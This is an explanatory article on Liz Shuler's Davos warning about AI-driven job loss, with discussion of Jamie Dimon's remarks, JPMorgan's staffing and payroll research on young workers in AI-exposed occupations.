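# The AFL-CIO president's warning at Davos of a revolution over AI and jobs

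## What Liz Shuler said at Davos

On 21 January 2026 Liz Shuler, president of the largest federation of labor unions in the United States, warned her audience at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Switzerland, that they would have a revolution if they used artificial intelligence (AI) to replace workers and left those workers "with no path forward". One sentence earlier she had said that unions would be "all in" if AI made jobs better. How seriously to take the warning depends on whether AI is putting people out of work, what people have done in the past when their work disappeared, and what a path forward has consisted of in practice.

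Shuler has led the AFL-CIO (the American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations) since her predecessor, Richard Trumka, died in 2021, and is the first woman in the post, according to the National Press Club's *AFL-CIO President Liz Shuler to discuss AI and the future of work*. Shuler (2023), in *AFL-CIO President Shuler’s Remarks Drafted for Delivery*, a speech for a Harvard conference on AI and democracy, recalled repeatedly seeing workers and companies collaborate on new technology as she came up through her home union, the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers. She asked why anyone would leave out the people who do the job. She made much the same case at Davos two years later, but added a warning of revolution.

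The AFL-CIO is a federation of unions that speaks and lobbies for its members, while the member unions bargain their own contracts with employers. On stage, Shuler counted 64 unions and 15 million workers. Other counts differ. *Liz Shuler*, an undated official biography from the Economic Development Administration, lists 57 unions and 12.5 million people, and by June 2026 Fortune (2026) was reporting 65 unions. The National Press Club describes the membership as nearly 15 million workers "in the U.S. and abroad". The inclusion of workers abroad matters because all US unions together had only about 14.7 million members in 2025, a tenth of American wage and salary workers. Most of the people whom AI might displace therefore have no union to bargain for them, though Shuler claims to speak for them as well.

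The World Economic Forum is a Geneva-based non-profit that brings political and business leaders together in Davos each January. Its *In pictures* (2026) reports that close to 3,000 people from 130 countries came to the 2026 meeting, held from 19 to 23 January, including 64 heads of state and government and nearly 830 chief executives and chairs. Landay and Parli (2026) observed in *What Davos Said About AI This Year* that AI dominated the discussions. The executives were mostly cheerful about it. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, forecast "jobs, jobs, jobs", according to a Reuters account that Dawn published as *‘Jobs, jobs, jobs’ the AI mantra in Davos* (2026). Some prominent guests were less cheerful. Kristalina Georgieva, head of the International Monetary Fund, spoke of a "tsunami" coming for entry-level jobs, as Bove (2026) reported in *‘Wake up, AI is for real.’*, and Jamie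 Dimon of JPMorgan Chase gave a warning similar to Shuler's on the same day.

Shuler spoke in a 45-minute session titled "Preventing Jobless Growth". Jobless growth is growth in output without growth in employment. Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist who directs Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab, moderated. The other panelists were Laura D'Andrea Tyson, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley; Valdis Dombrovskis, the European Union's commissioner for economy and productivity; Ravi Kumar, chief executive of the technology services company Cognizant; and Jonas Prising, chief executive of the staffing company ManpowerGroup.

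Digital Watch's *Preventing Jobless Growth* (2026) includes a transcript of the whole session, but a number of lines appear under the wrong name. For instance, "I've been sitting here waiting to speak" is attributed to Brynjolfsson, although the rest of the sentence, about representing all the people under discussion, can only be Shuler's. The machine-made summary above the transcript also has sentences in quotation marks that nobody says in the transcript. The Forum's recording is the authority on who said what. The revolution remark is unlikely to be misattributed, because it falls in the middle of a long passage under Shuler's name and the progressive news site Common Dreams (2026) quoted it as hers that week.

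### Output divided by input

Brynjolfsson began by defining productivity as output divided by input. He thought people at Davos were telling two stories about it that they seldom connected, a happy one about growth and a worried one about where the jobs would come from. Both stories concern the same ratio, since productivity rises when either output grows or input shrinks.

Suppose 100 workers make 1,000 units, or 10 each, and a new technology raises productivity by 25%, to 12.5 units each. The firm can keep all 100 workers and make 1,250 units, or keep only 80 workers and still make 1,000. The productivity statistics are the same in both cases.

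| | Workers | Units | Units per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Same staff, more output | 100 | 1,250 | 12.5 |
| Same output, fewer staff | 80 | 1,000 | 12.5 |
| More output and more staff | 110 | 1,375 | 12.5 |

The last row is there because even the kinder of the two cases is jobless growth. Output has risen by a quarter and the firm has hired nobody, so the 100 keep their jobs but someone looking for a first job is no better off. Employment rises only if the firm can sell enough for output to grow faster than productivity. In a real example from the same meeting, Rob Goldstein, chief operating officer of BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, told reporters that the company was "very focused on keeping our headcount flat as we continue to grow", Dawn reported. He meant this as reassurance that BlackRock was using AI to expand and not to cut jobs.

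Automation and augmentation, two terms that recur throughout the debate, both relate to this fraction. Automation means using a machine or program to do a task in place of a worker, while augmentation means using one to help a worker do more or better work. In a call center, a program that answers customers automates the calls, and one that suggests replies to a human agent augments the agent. People usually associate automation with the 80 workers and augmentation with the 1,250 units. Brynjolfsson found some evidence for this in his study of payroll data, where employment grew among those who used AI to augment their work.

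The association is loose, however. Brynjolfsson also cited his research on call centers, in which agents who used AI became about 14% more productive on average. If customers make no more calls, 88 such agents can do the work of 100, and the employer can let 12 go without automating any calls. "Automate" and "augment" describe what happens to a task, but the number of workers also depends on how much demand for the product grows, so an employer who promises only to augment has not promised to keep its workers.

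### Shuler's argument

Shuler spoke last in the opening round. She started with problems that predate AI. The economy "isn't working for working people now," she said, citing inequality at its highest levels, people holding two and three jobs to keep up, and 40% of American workers without $400 for an emergency. In her account, AI makes this insecurity worse. She said people wake up and find some new technology "landing on them in their jobs" when nobody has trained them for it or asked them about it, so "of course" they are anxious. On this account, even modest displacement, meaning the loss of jobs to technology or to other places, could produce a large reaction because so many people have so little to fall back on.

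Shuler proposed involving workers at the beginning of the process, or "upstream", instead of at the end. If a company wants to use AI in transportation, she said, bus drivers should be in the laboratory with the developers. The AFL-CIO has a partnership with Microsoft for that purpose. She said unions are "not anti-technology" and that working people had helped society through every industrial revolution by taming the technology and learning to use it well.

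Shuler called the choice between augmenting workers and replacing them "the big question". She said unions were "all in" if everyone could agree that the purpose of AI was "to make our jobs better and safer and easier, more productive". But if "you're looking to just de-skill, dehumanize, replace workers" and to "put people out on the street with no path forward", she said, "absolutely, you're going to have a revolution".

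Shuler's offer and warning do not clearly cover mixed cases. A firm that goes from 100 workers to 80 may well make the remaining 80 jobs safer and easier, which partly meets the conditions of both. The warning, on its most natural reading, applies only to replacement "with no path forward", a phrase Shuler did not define. The obvious candidates for a path forward are notice before a layoff, retraining, income support and comparable work, which differ enormously in what they cost and in how much of a lost livelihood they restore. Employers could provide a path forward at little cost if a few weeks of notice counted, but few large layoffs would meet the standard if it required a comparable job.

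She then said that if AI raises productivity, the workers "who make these industries happen" need to share in the gain, and that this meant talking about taxes and redistribution, "a dirty word around here". She wanted to discuss the quality of jobs as well as their number, and asked whether the new ones could sustain a family. "One job should be enough," she said. The offer alone does not include her demand that workers share in the gain. If AI makes a job safer and more productive but the pay stays the same, the worker has a better job and no share of the gain. In the example, if 100 workers now make 1,250 units at the old wage, all the gain from the extra 250 goes to somebody else.

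Shuler's last topic was data about workers. Her example was the women's professional basketball players, who were then negotiating a contract and whom an AI system constantly judges. She then turned to collective bargaining, in which a union and an employer negotiate a binding contract on pay and conditions. She called it a tool that "gives workers a seat at the table" in deciding how an employer uses such data. This addresses a gap in her earlier argument. A bus driver in a laboratory can tell developers how to improve the product, but cannot stop the bus company from using the finished product to cut routes or staff. A contract can bind the company, but only if the workers have a union to sign it.

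### The $400 claim

The figure of 40% almost certainly goes back to a question that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has asked American adults every year since 2013. The Federal Reserve's *Savings and Investments* reports that in the latest round, from October 2025, 63% said they would cover an unexpected $400 expense entirely with cash, savings or a credit card paid off at the next statement. The remaining 37% rounds to Shuler's number. The share had not changed for several years, so the previous round would have given her the same figure.

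But the 37% includes people who have $400 and would not pay that way because they prefer to keep it as a buffer. Only 12% of adults said that they could not pay the expense by any means. The Federal Reserve also asked adults for the largest emergency expense they could handle from savings alone. 18% gave a figure under $100, and another 12% gave one between $100 and $499. The share who lack $400 in savings must therefore be between 18% and 30%, so Shuler's claim, as she worded it, is too high. All these figures are for adults, including retired people and students, whereas Shuler spoke of workers.

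Another figure from the same survey would have supported her point better, because losing a job costs much more than $400. In that survey, 30% of adults said that they could not cover three months of expenses if they lost their main source of income, even by borrowing, selling things or drawing on other savings. Without a path forward, these people would be in difficulty within weeks.

The Federal Reserve's *Economic Well-Being of U.S. Households in 2025* (2026) partly supports what Shuler said about anxiety. The share of adults who called finding or keeping a job a minor or major concern rose from 37% in 2024 to 42% in 2025. About a quarter rated the national economy as good or excellent, roughly half the share in 2019. Yet 73% said they were doing at least okay financially. One in four workers had used generative AI on the job in the previous month, and these workers were more likely to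 expect it to help their careers than to fear that it would replace them. Workers who had not used it saw fewer benefits, the Federal Reserve (2026) added when it released the results. That pattern is compatible with Shuler's complaint about technology imposed on people from above, but it has other possible explanations. Workers with a graduate degree were more than four times as likely to use AI as those with a high school education or less, and they may have better prospects with or without it.

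### What "revolution" could mean

Common Dreams reported the remark under a summary that said Shuler warned of "a large-scale revolt" and named its targets as "the billionaires and corporate titans currently directing AI developments". Both phrases are the reporter's. Shuler said "you", which could mean the employers on the panel, the executives in the audience, the developers of AI, or anyone planning to replace workers. The difference has some practical importance because the people who build AI systems and the people who decide on layoffs mostly work for different companies. Common Dreams also left out that Shuler had just promised her support on certain conditions.

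Shuler did not say what kind of revolution she meant. Literally, the word means an uprising, with crowds, broken property and perhaps a fallen government. It can also mean lawful political upheaval, in which angry voters replace the parties in power with people who will tax or restrict AI. Union leaders sometimes use it loosely for a wave of strikes.

These readings require very different amounts of evidence. Strikes happen every year, so on the loosest reading the warning is almost certain to come true. But a strike works by withholding labor, and people who have already lost their jobs have none to withhold. Workers can strike to prevent displacement or in sympathy with those who have lost their jobs, but the displaced themselves would need some other means. The strike reading also fits poorly with the AFL-CIO's role, since its member unions do the bargaining and nine in ten American employees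 belong to none of them. At the other extreme, an uprising would be so rare in a rich democracy that the word "absolutely" would need a great deal of support, and she gave none.

Shuler's statements before and after Davos favor the political reading. Her essay *Social dialogue cannot happen without working people being heard*, which the Forum published ahead of the meeting, listed "the risks of destabilizing social and political responses to AI" among several forces pushing the world toward disaster, alongside financial crisis and climate change. She proposed negotiation between unions, business and government as the way to avoid such responses. The essay also uses "revolution" in a favorable sense, saying that AI "should unleash a productivity revolution", with higher wages and more free time. In April 2026 she called unregulated AI "the single biggest threat to working people of our lifetime".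 She described an ordinary political response, invoking the 2026 midterm and 2028 presidential elections and saying that the federation would press lawmakers of both parties, according to the National Press Club's *AFL-CIO's Shuler says AI will be labor's next big battleground*.

When Shuler said "You're going to have a revolution," she was predicting what other people would do. She neither called for a revolution nor offered to lead one. But a forecast from the head of a federation with 15 million members is also a bargaining move, a way of warning employers that the alternative to dealing with unions is something worse. That warning would be useful to her whether or not she thought a revolution was likely.

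### What the other panelists thought

Nobody on the panel expected mass unemployment to last. Tyson said there was no evidence so far of long-term technological unemployment. New technology and changes in demand alter what people do and which sectors hire, but employment recovers. The new jobs may be in another place or require skills that displaced workers do not have, and she described the appearance of new kinds of work, as traced by the economist David Autor, as "a 40-year process". A worker who loses a job at 45 will have left the labor market before such a process ends. Tyson's reassurance about the long run and Shuler's warning about people on the street can both be true because they concern different people.

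Dombrovskis reported more favorable conditions. Unemployment in the European Union was at a historic low, and the supply of workers was already shrinking as the population aged. If 20 of a firm's 100 workers are about to retire, making the same 1,000 units with the other 80 solves a problem. He accepted that some occupations would disappear and emphasized training people for others. Prising also thought the transition was the real issue. He said large companies would retrain their staff because they had the money and needed to compete. Smaller companies, which provide most employment, might not, and he looked to public policy to help there.

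Kumar made the most hopeful case, calling AI "an equalizer" because it lowers the barriers to skilled work. He said AI had raised productivity at Cognizant by 36% for the less productive half of workers and 17% for the more productive half, and that the company had hired more school graduates in the past year than ever before. With those gains, a worker in the less productive half who had produced 60% as much as a colleague in the other half would now produce about 70% as much. Brynjolfsson had found a similar pattern in call centers. These findings are decent evidence that AI can narrow the performance gap between workers who keep their jobs, but they don't measure its effect on pay, and one company's hiring is weak evidence about the labor market as a whole.

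Tyson was troubled by pay, and described her view of how the gains are divided as "dystopian". She said that during the digital revolution of recent decades, middle-skill, middle-income jobs had disappeared, real wages had failed to keep up with productivity, and labor's share of national income had fallen while capital's share rose. "The productivity surplus is going to capital", she said. Kumar's figures do not address this point, since two workers can become more equal to each other while both lose ground to the owners of the firm. Tyson was an ally for Shuler, who was on the same stage and complained a few minutes later that sharing the gains had received little discussion "here".

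Tyson also asked why any company would choose augmentation. Where labor makes up a large part of costs, and much of it is low-skilled work that machines can easily do, she believed the incentive is "to automate it away". For example, if wages are 60% of a firm's costs and a new program lets it dismiss 20 of its 100 equally paid workers, it saves 12% of its total costs, before paying for the program. If wages are only 10% of costs, the same dismissals save 2%, and managers may well decide that it is not worth the trouble. On this view, Cognizant and the companies that Prising praised were behaving well despite this incentive, and goodwill would not make other companies follow.

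The panelists offered some answers. Brynjolfsson thought that taxes favored automation too much, that chief executives focused too much on cutting costs, and that AI researchers measured their systems by how well the machine performs alone. He was working on tests that score a human and a machine together. Kumar said that companies cut costs when they cannot grow. This fits the bottom row of the table, where strong enough demand gives a more productive firm a reason to hire. Tyson had also put strong demand across the economy first on her list for policymakers.

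Tyson and Shuler disagreed about who should make these choices. Tyson assumed that in a market system companies would ultimately make them, and governments would respond by training people for the jobs that companies expected to create. Shuler wanted workers to take part in the decision. The panel never openly discussed this disagreement or Shuler's warning. When Shuler finished her main remarks, Brynjolfsson said that all of them wanted shared prosperity and picked up the theme of augmentation. Tyson later said that she loved the example of the bus drivers. The only question from the audience was about development aid. The word "revolution" came up again only when Dombrovskis mentioned the first industrial revolution.

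Shuler was again the last panelist to speak in the closing round. She asked whether anyone could give her "an example of a transition that really went well", and cited the loss of American manufacturing as one that had not. Brynjolfsson agreed with her that workers should be at the center of this transition, then ended the session without anyone answering her question.

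## The same warning from the head of JPMorgan Chase

Jamie Dimon, chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, the largest bank in the United States, gave a similar warning in Davos on the day of Shuler's panel. In an interview with Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of The Economist, he said that AI "may go too fast for society" and that sudden mass layoffs could spark "civil unrest", Banking Dive reported. Dimon does not represent union members, so he lacks the motive that might lead Shuler to exaggerate.

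Dimon does have a different kind of interest in the issue, because his bank loses money when people lose their jobs and stop paying their debts. JPMorgan Chase (2026) reported about $250 billion in outstanding credit card loans at the end of June. When an analyst asked in February whether white-collar layoffs could lead to defaults on cards and car loans, Dimon said "Absolutely".

### Two million truck drivers

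Dimon's argument rests on one example, which Computer Weekly's *JPMorgan CEO urges slowdown of AI roll-out to ‘save society’* reports most fully. The United States has about two million commercial truck drivers. Dimon said that if driverless trucks replaced them all at once, they could go from making $150,000 a year to $25,000 in their next jobs. He asked whether anyone should do that, and answered, "No, you will have civil unrest, so phase it in."

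Dimon expects trouble even without mass unemployment, because two million drivers would become much poorer at the same time. Every driver in his example finds another job, but by his figures they would lose a total of $250 billion a year.

Those figures are shaky. Dimon put average pay at $120,000 when he repeated the example a month later, while the Bureau of Labor Statistics put median pay for drivers of heavy trucks at about $57,000 in 2024. A driver at the median whose pay fell to $25,000 would still lose more than half of it, so the argument still holds, but the total loss would be smaller, at roughly $64 billion.

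His remedies were a slower rollout, retraining, relocation, early retirement and income assistance. In February he suggested spreading the rollout over five years, which would mean replacing 400,000 of the 2 million drivers each year. If drivers work for 40 years and their ages are evenly spread, an eighth of them, or 250,000, would reach retirement during those five years anyway. Even with the slower rollout, the other 1.75 million would need to retire early or find decent work.

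Most of the plan therefore depends on retraining and income support, and Dimon conceded that the American record on these was bad. Minton Beddoes brought up Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal program for workers who lose their jobs to foreign trade, and called it "incredibly poorly done". Dimon agreed and said the country needed something that would work this time, but he did not say what. In February he told a room of financial analysts to write down what they thought the policy should be.

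### A limit on layoffs

Minton Beddoes then asked whether Dimon wanted the government to tell him he could not lay off large numbers of people at JPMorgan. "We would agree," he said, "if we have to do that to save society." Umoh (2026) reported in *Jamie Dimon says government should have power to intervene* that Dimon thought local negotiation between governments and employers would work better than sweeping federal mandates. He also wanted governments to offer companies incentives to retrain workers and slow the pace of change.

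Some coverage made Dimon sound more enthusiastic than he was. He had conceded the idea under questioning, but Fore (2026) appeared under the headline *JPMorgan CEO Jamie Dimon says he welcomes government ban on mass-firing people*. When Ebrahim Poonawala, a Bank of America analyst, asked about the idea at an investor meeting on 23 February, Dimon replied that he "wasn't talking about banning layoffs", according to the bank's transcript, *2026 Company Update* (JPMorganChase, 2026). His reply was fair in that Minton Beddoes had raised the idea, but he had accepted it for an emergency.

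A chief executive could have a good reason to accept such a limit. Dimon said in Davos that the bank would lose business if it adopted AI more slowly than its rivals, which now include payment companies such as Stripe and PayPal. A rule that bound every bank would let each of them protect its staff without losing customers to the others. But this reasoning favors a national rule, and Dimon preferred local deals. A bank that agreed with one city to delay layoffs would still compete with banks that had made no such promise.

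He also made clear that JPMorgan would not wait for any of this, saying of AI, "We're going to deploy it." In February he said that the truck drivers were a question of public policy and not about JPMorgan.

### Speed, and who decides

Dimon and Shuler both tied the risk of unrest to how employers and governments handle displacement, and Dimon's remedies are a fair guess at what Shuler meant by a path forward. Her warning would not apply to a driver who had five years' notice, a working retraining program and an income in the meantime, because that driver would not be "on the street".

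Dimon's plan would leave Shuler's other demands unmet. Business and government would make the decisions, whereas Shuler wanted workers involved before anyone builds the truck. Dimon also worried mainly about the pace of change, so replacing drivers slowly enough to avoid unrest would largely satisfy him, even if they had no part in planning it.

Dimon and Shuler also differ on who gains from AI. On the bank's 14 July earnings call, transcribed in StatementDog's *摩根大通 (JPM) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), Dimon said that the "ultimate beneficiary of AI will be our customers". When every bank can buy similar tools, he argued, competition forces them to pass on the savings in lower prices and better service. If banks could keep the savings, he said, 20 years of computerization would have given JPMorgan profit margins of 80%. Shuler wanted workers to share in the gain, and Tyson had said on Shuler's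 panel that it was going to capital. If Dimon is right, after a few years employers would have little of the gain left to share with workers, who would benefit mostly as customers, and cheaper banking would do little for those who had lost their salaries.

### Other views at Davos

Others at the meeting doubted parts of this picture, though none was answering Dimon directly. Dawn reported that Huang of Nvidia expected higher pay and more jobs for plumbers, electricians and steelworkers as companies built the infrastructure. If so, some displaced workers could find jobs far better than stocking shelves at $25,000. But they would have to qualify first, and an electrician's apprenticeship usually takes four or five years, about as long as Dimon's entire phase-in. Huang's forecast is therefore a better reason to expect new jobs than to oppose helping people who lose old ones.

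Two executives told Reuters that companies planning layoffs anyway would use AI as an excuse. This is somewhat plausible, since a survey by the advisory firm PwC found that only one in eight chief executives believed AI was both lowering costs and bringing in revenue. If the two executives are right, counts of layoffs that companies attribute to AI will overstate the number AI caused, and slowing the technology would save fewer jobs than Dimon supposed. People might be just as angry, though, because workers who are told that AI took their jobs have little means of checking.

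Luc Triangle, general secretary of the International Trade Union Confederation, gave a different reason for the anxiety, saying that workers see AI "as a threat" where they have little say in how employers introduce it. His view is close to Shuler's and implies that a retraining plan drawn up by companies and officials would leave much of the fear in place. Christy Hoffman of UNI Global Union, which represents 20 million workers, said more bluntly that a "productivity tool" often means "doing more with fewer workers".

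### JPMorgan's staff in 2026

JPMorgan is a useful test of that remark because Dimon has forecast how many people it will employ. He said in Davos that the bank would probably have fewer employees in five years, even as it grew around the world. That would be jobless growth. So far its number of employees has risen, according to the bank's July filing.

| End of | Employees | Change over the quarter |
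|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 317,160 | |
| September 2025 | 318,153 | +993 |
| December 2025 | 318,512 | +359 |
| March 2026 | 320,079 | +1,567 |
| June 2026 | 320,560 | +481 |

The bank's staff grew by 3,400 people over the year, or about 1%. Revenue rose by 15% over the same period, excluding one-off items, according to AllMind's *Q2 2026 JPMorgan Chase & Co Earnings Call* (2026). Much of the extra revenue came from an exceptionally busy stock market, and a trader can handle a larger order without a larger staff, so it would be a mistake to credit AI with the difference. The bank also listed the hiring of front-office staff, who deal with clients, among the reasons for its rising costs. It gave the same reason in October, as the Chinese financial site 金融界 reported in *摩根大通(JPM.US)Q3电话会* (2026).

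JPMorgan's total headcount can stay steady while the mix of people it employs changes a lot. In June Dimon said the bank would hire more AI specialists and fewer bankers (Herrera, 2026, *JPMorgan poaches Nomura's international AI strategy chief*). The bank also went from about 500 AI applications in January to almost 1,000 in July, and Dimon considered 50 of those really important.

The bank's internal language model provides the best indication of what this could mean for jobs. In February Dimon said that 150,000 employees used it every week and thought it saved them four hours each. If they are right, it saves 600,000 hours a week, the working time of 15,000 full-time employees. He added that the bank did not count those hours as a reduction in staff. Saving employees time does not necessarily mean their employer needs fewer of them, particularly if the saving is four hours each, spread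 across half the company. Employees' own estimates of time saved are also weak evidence.

### The 30 to 40% cuts

In July several outlets reported that AI had eliminated 30 to 40% of jobs in parts of the bank. The figure comes from Dimon. On the earnings call Saul Martinez, an analyst at HSBC, mentioned that the payments company Block had cut 40% of its workforce and asked whether a bank could do something similar. Dimon said that JPMorgan had "discrete areas where we did reduce jobs by 30% or 40%".

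The headline *Dimon says AI already eliminated 30 to 40 percent of jobs*, from The Next Web (2026), places the cuts in "some JPMorgan divisions". That suggests something much bigger than "discrete areas", because JPMorgan's main divisions employ tens of thousands of people. Dimon didn't say how many areas there were or how large they were, so the percentage alone doesn't show how many jobs were cut. If the areas had 4,000 employees in total, a 35% cut would remove 1,400 jobs, fewer than the bank added in the first quarter of 2026 alone. If they had 40,000, it would remove 14,000, and the bank would have needed to hire many more people elsewhere for its total to keep rising.

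Dimon said that most of the people affected had received offers of other jobs. The English transcript garbles the sentence slightly, but People Matters' *AI has cut staffing by up to 40% in parts of JPMorgan* gives the same meaning. In February he had told investors that the bank had "displaced people from AI", had offered them other jobs and had "huge redeployment plans". Jennifer Piepszak, the bank's chief operating officer, wrote in her spring letter to shareholders, *Future-Ready by Design*, that the bank would "upskill, reskill and redeploy" its staff. She added that "the goal is not fewer headcount", although some jobs would probably need fewer people.

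These statements are consistent, but they all come from the bank's management. Most people received an offer, but some did not. An offer may also involve lower pay or a move to another city, and an employee who turns it down leaves the company. Neither Dimon nor Piepszak said how many people had accepted, what the new jobs paid, how many had completed retraining, or how many the bank had dismissed. Outsiders can check the total headcount in the bank's filings, but they can't tell from it what happened to a particular displaced employee.

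A day after the earnings call, Revell (2026) reported in *Dimon urges calm over fear about AI's impact on jobs* that Dimon wanted people to "stop being breathless" about AI and job losses. He argued that technology had always created new jobs, and said that JPMorgan was retraining and moving its workers. His tone had changed markedly since January, but the two positions are compatible. In January he had said that unrest would depend on how fast workers were displaced, and in February he said that he was "not predicting this is going to be a problem", only that business and government should start planning in case it became one. Still, he had told analysts on the July call that the bank was in the midst of a "mini revolution" and that the effects of AI would arrive faster than those of earlier computing, which by his own January argument is a reason to plan.

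The bank's reassurance is also weaker if Dimon's forecast is right. A company can move displaced staff into other jobs as long as it has vacancies, and JPMorgan has had them because it is growing. If it shrinks as he expects, it will have fewer vacancies just when more employees need one. It could still avoid layoffs by not replacing people who leave. If 5% of employees left each year, for example, the bank could go from 320,000 people to about 248,000 in five years without laying anyone off, but job seekers would have about 72,000 fewer jobs to apply for.

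## What payroll data show about AI and jobs

The best American data on AI and employment suggest that employers are already hiring fewer young workers in some occupations, though economists disagree about how much of the decline is due to AI.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracks employment by age and occupation using records from ADP, which runs payroll for US firms that employ more than 26 million people. Brynjolfsson described an earlier version of the study when he opened the Davos panel. The first version came out in August 2025. The August 2026 revision, with data through June 2026, changes some of the results he quoted.

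### How the study works

ADP's records list each firm's workers every month, with their age, job title and pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues kept only firms that appear in every month from January 2021 to June 2026, because otherwise a firm that switched to another payroll company would look like it had fired everyone. That left between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers each month.

They then matched each job title to an occupation, and each occupation to a score for its exposure to AI. An occupation is exposed if current AI could do or help with many of its tasks. The main scores come from a 2024 study by Eloundou and colleagues. Meng and Chen explain in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that a task counts in full if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, and counts half if the model would need extra software to do so. An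 occupation with ten equal tasks scores 0.5 if a model could speed up four of them this much alone and two more with extra software. A high score does not mean that the job will disappear, since demand for the work may also grow.

The researchers sorted the occupations into five groups by score. Software developers and customer service representatives are in the most exposed group and home health aides are near the bottom, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which updates the main results every month. The researchers compared workers of different ages within each group. The youngest bracket in the main results is 22 to 25, although Brynjolfsson said 22 to 26 on stage. Older workers provide a check, because if software companies simply had fewer customers, 45-year-old developers should be losing work too.

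Employment in the whole sample grew by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. It grew by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, so there is no sign of mass displacement. In the two most exposed fifths, the number of workers aged 35 to 49 rose by about 10%, but the number aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11%. In the other three fifths, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 rose by about 10%.

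### What a relative decline means

Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate from these last two figures that employment of young workers in exposed occupations is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones. If each group had started with 100 young workers, the exposed occupations would now have 89 and the others 110. The exposed occupations would need 21 more workers to keep pace, and 21 is 19% of 110.

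Only about half of this gap comes from falling employment in the exposed occupations, and the rest from growth in other occupations. If the exposed occupations had stayed at 100 while the others grew to 123, the relative decline would still be 19%, even though no jobs had disappeared.

The calculation can also count the same person twice. Suppose the exposed and less exposed groups each start with 100 workers, and ten graduates become home health aides instead of programmers. The exposed group falls to 90 and the other rises to 110, a relative decline of 18%, even though all 200 people are working. Something like this may have happened on a large scale, because total employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the sample fell by only 2%. That is still a poor result, since employment grew in every older age group, but it is much less alarming than 19%.

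### Why 13%, 16% and 19% are not a trend

Brynjolfsson told the Davos audience that the decline was about 13%, and about 16% on newer data. These two figures were calculated differently from the 19%, so the three together don't show a steady worsening. The original *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* estimated the 13% decline "after controlling for firm-level shocks", which means that it compared exposed and less exposed jobs inside the same firm in the same month. If a firm cuts a tenth of its young staff in every kind of job, this method excludes that cut and counts only an additional fall in the exposed jobs.

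The adjustment guards against the possibility that young workers in jobs exposed to AI happen to work for struggling firms. But it may also remove job losses that AI caused, such as when AI takes away a firm's customers and the whole firm shrinks.

The 2026 revision uses a better method of matching occupations to exposure scores and fills in many of the job titles missing from roughly 30% of the sample. The simple comparison of employment barely changed, but the firm-adjusted estimates changed more. The table gives these estimates in log points, and one log point is about 1% for changes of this size. The p-value is the probability of getting an estimate at least this far from zero if there were no difference.

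| Workers aged 22 to 25 | Most exposed fifth | Second most exposed fifth |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 release | −11.7 (p = 0.02) | −10.5 (p = 0.02) |
| Data to June 2026, same rules for including firms | −5.3 (p = 0.26) | −12.8 (p = 0.02) |
| Data to June 2026, looser rules | −6.8 (p = 0.03) | −11.3 (p = 0.003) |

The effect that Brynjolfsson reported at Davos has roughly halved for the most exposed jobs, and it is no longer statistically significant under the original rules. The estimate for the second most exposed fifth has held up. This counts slightly against the idea that AI is the cause, since the most exposed jobs should show the largest fall. Only the unadjusted figures are comparable over time, and they went from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026.

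### Fewer hires, not more departures

Brynjolfsson and colleagues traced the employment gap between young workers in the most and least AI-exposed occupations to weaker hiring. Departures had fallen since 2022, and for young workers the drop was no smaller in highly exposed jobs than in jobs with little exposure. A wave of layoffs would have pushed departures up. Base pay has hardly diverged between exposed and less exposed jobs, though the records leave out bonuses and shares.

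In *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, Dominski and Lee (2025) similarly found no rise in unemployment among workers under 30 in the occupations more exposed to AI, but fewer people entering those occupations from unemployment or from outside the labor force. Most of their estimates are imprecise. They also note that unemployment figures for an occupation can miss the problem, because a graduate who never gets a first programming job does not count as an unemployed programmer.

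### Automating and augmenting

At Davos, Brynjolfsson said that employment was growing among people who used AI to augment their work. The evidence for this is about occupations, because ADP's records don't show how individual workers use AI. Anthropic classifies conversations with its chatbot, Claude, by whether the user hands over a task or works on it with the AI. The researchers used these data to compare employment in occupations where one kind of use or the other was more common.

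Among workers aged 22 to 25, an increase of one standard deviation in an occupation's automation score was associated with about 10% lower employment growth, and the association weakened with age. Augmentation had no reliable relationship with employment growth among young workers, but it had a small positive one among workers over 40, at about 2% per standard deviation.

The automation result is some of the better evidence that AI is involved, since it is hard to see why interest rates would hurt young people specifically in the jobs where Claude's users delegate most. The augmentation result is weaker than Brynjolfsson made it sound. It gives little reason to hope that employers who choose augmentation will hire more young people, although they do not seem to hire fewer.

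### Other explanations

The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and higher rates discourage hiring. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) replies that the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to be the least exposed to AI. In the August revision, accounting for this sensitivity left the gap between the most and least exposed fifths at 18%. The reply is good but incomplete, because its measure of sensitivity comes from rate changes before 2020 and does not distinguish young workers from old. The gap kept widening after rates had peaked, which supports the paper's case.

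Technology companies also hired too many people during the pandemic and then cut back. Leaving out computer occupations barely changes the result, and leaving out technology firms changes it only a little. But the boom and bust extended well beyond technology. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations, relative to the least exposed, rose by 13 percentage points between 2018–2019 and mid-2020 and has since fallen by 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the earlier rise, but over-hiring cannot easily explain the other 17, which took relative employment below its starting level. The authors conceded in February that other factors probably explain at least part of the early decline, since the firm-adjusted fall became significant only in 2024.

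Education is a bigger problem for the study. When the researchers account for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the 18% gap shrinks to 9% and is only marginally significant. Something other than AI may have hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Or AI may be hurting graduates in particular, because language models are best at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks. Graduates make up no more than 35% of workers in any of the least exposed occupations, so the data cannot really separate these explanations.

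Since 2022 American employers have hired and fired fewer people, which helps those who have jobs and hurts those looking for their first. This slump would most affect occupations that recruit graduates at 22, with or without AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that they see a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21, where it matters less whether an occupation recruits new graduates.

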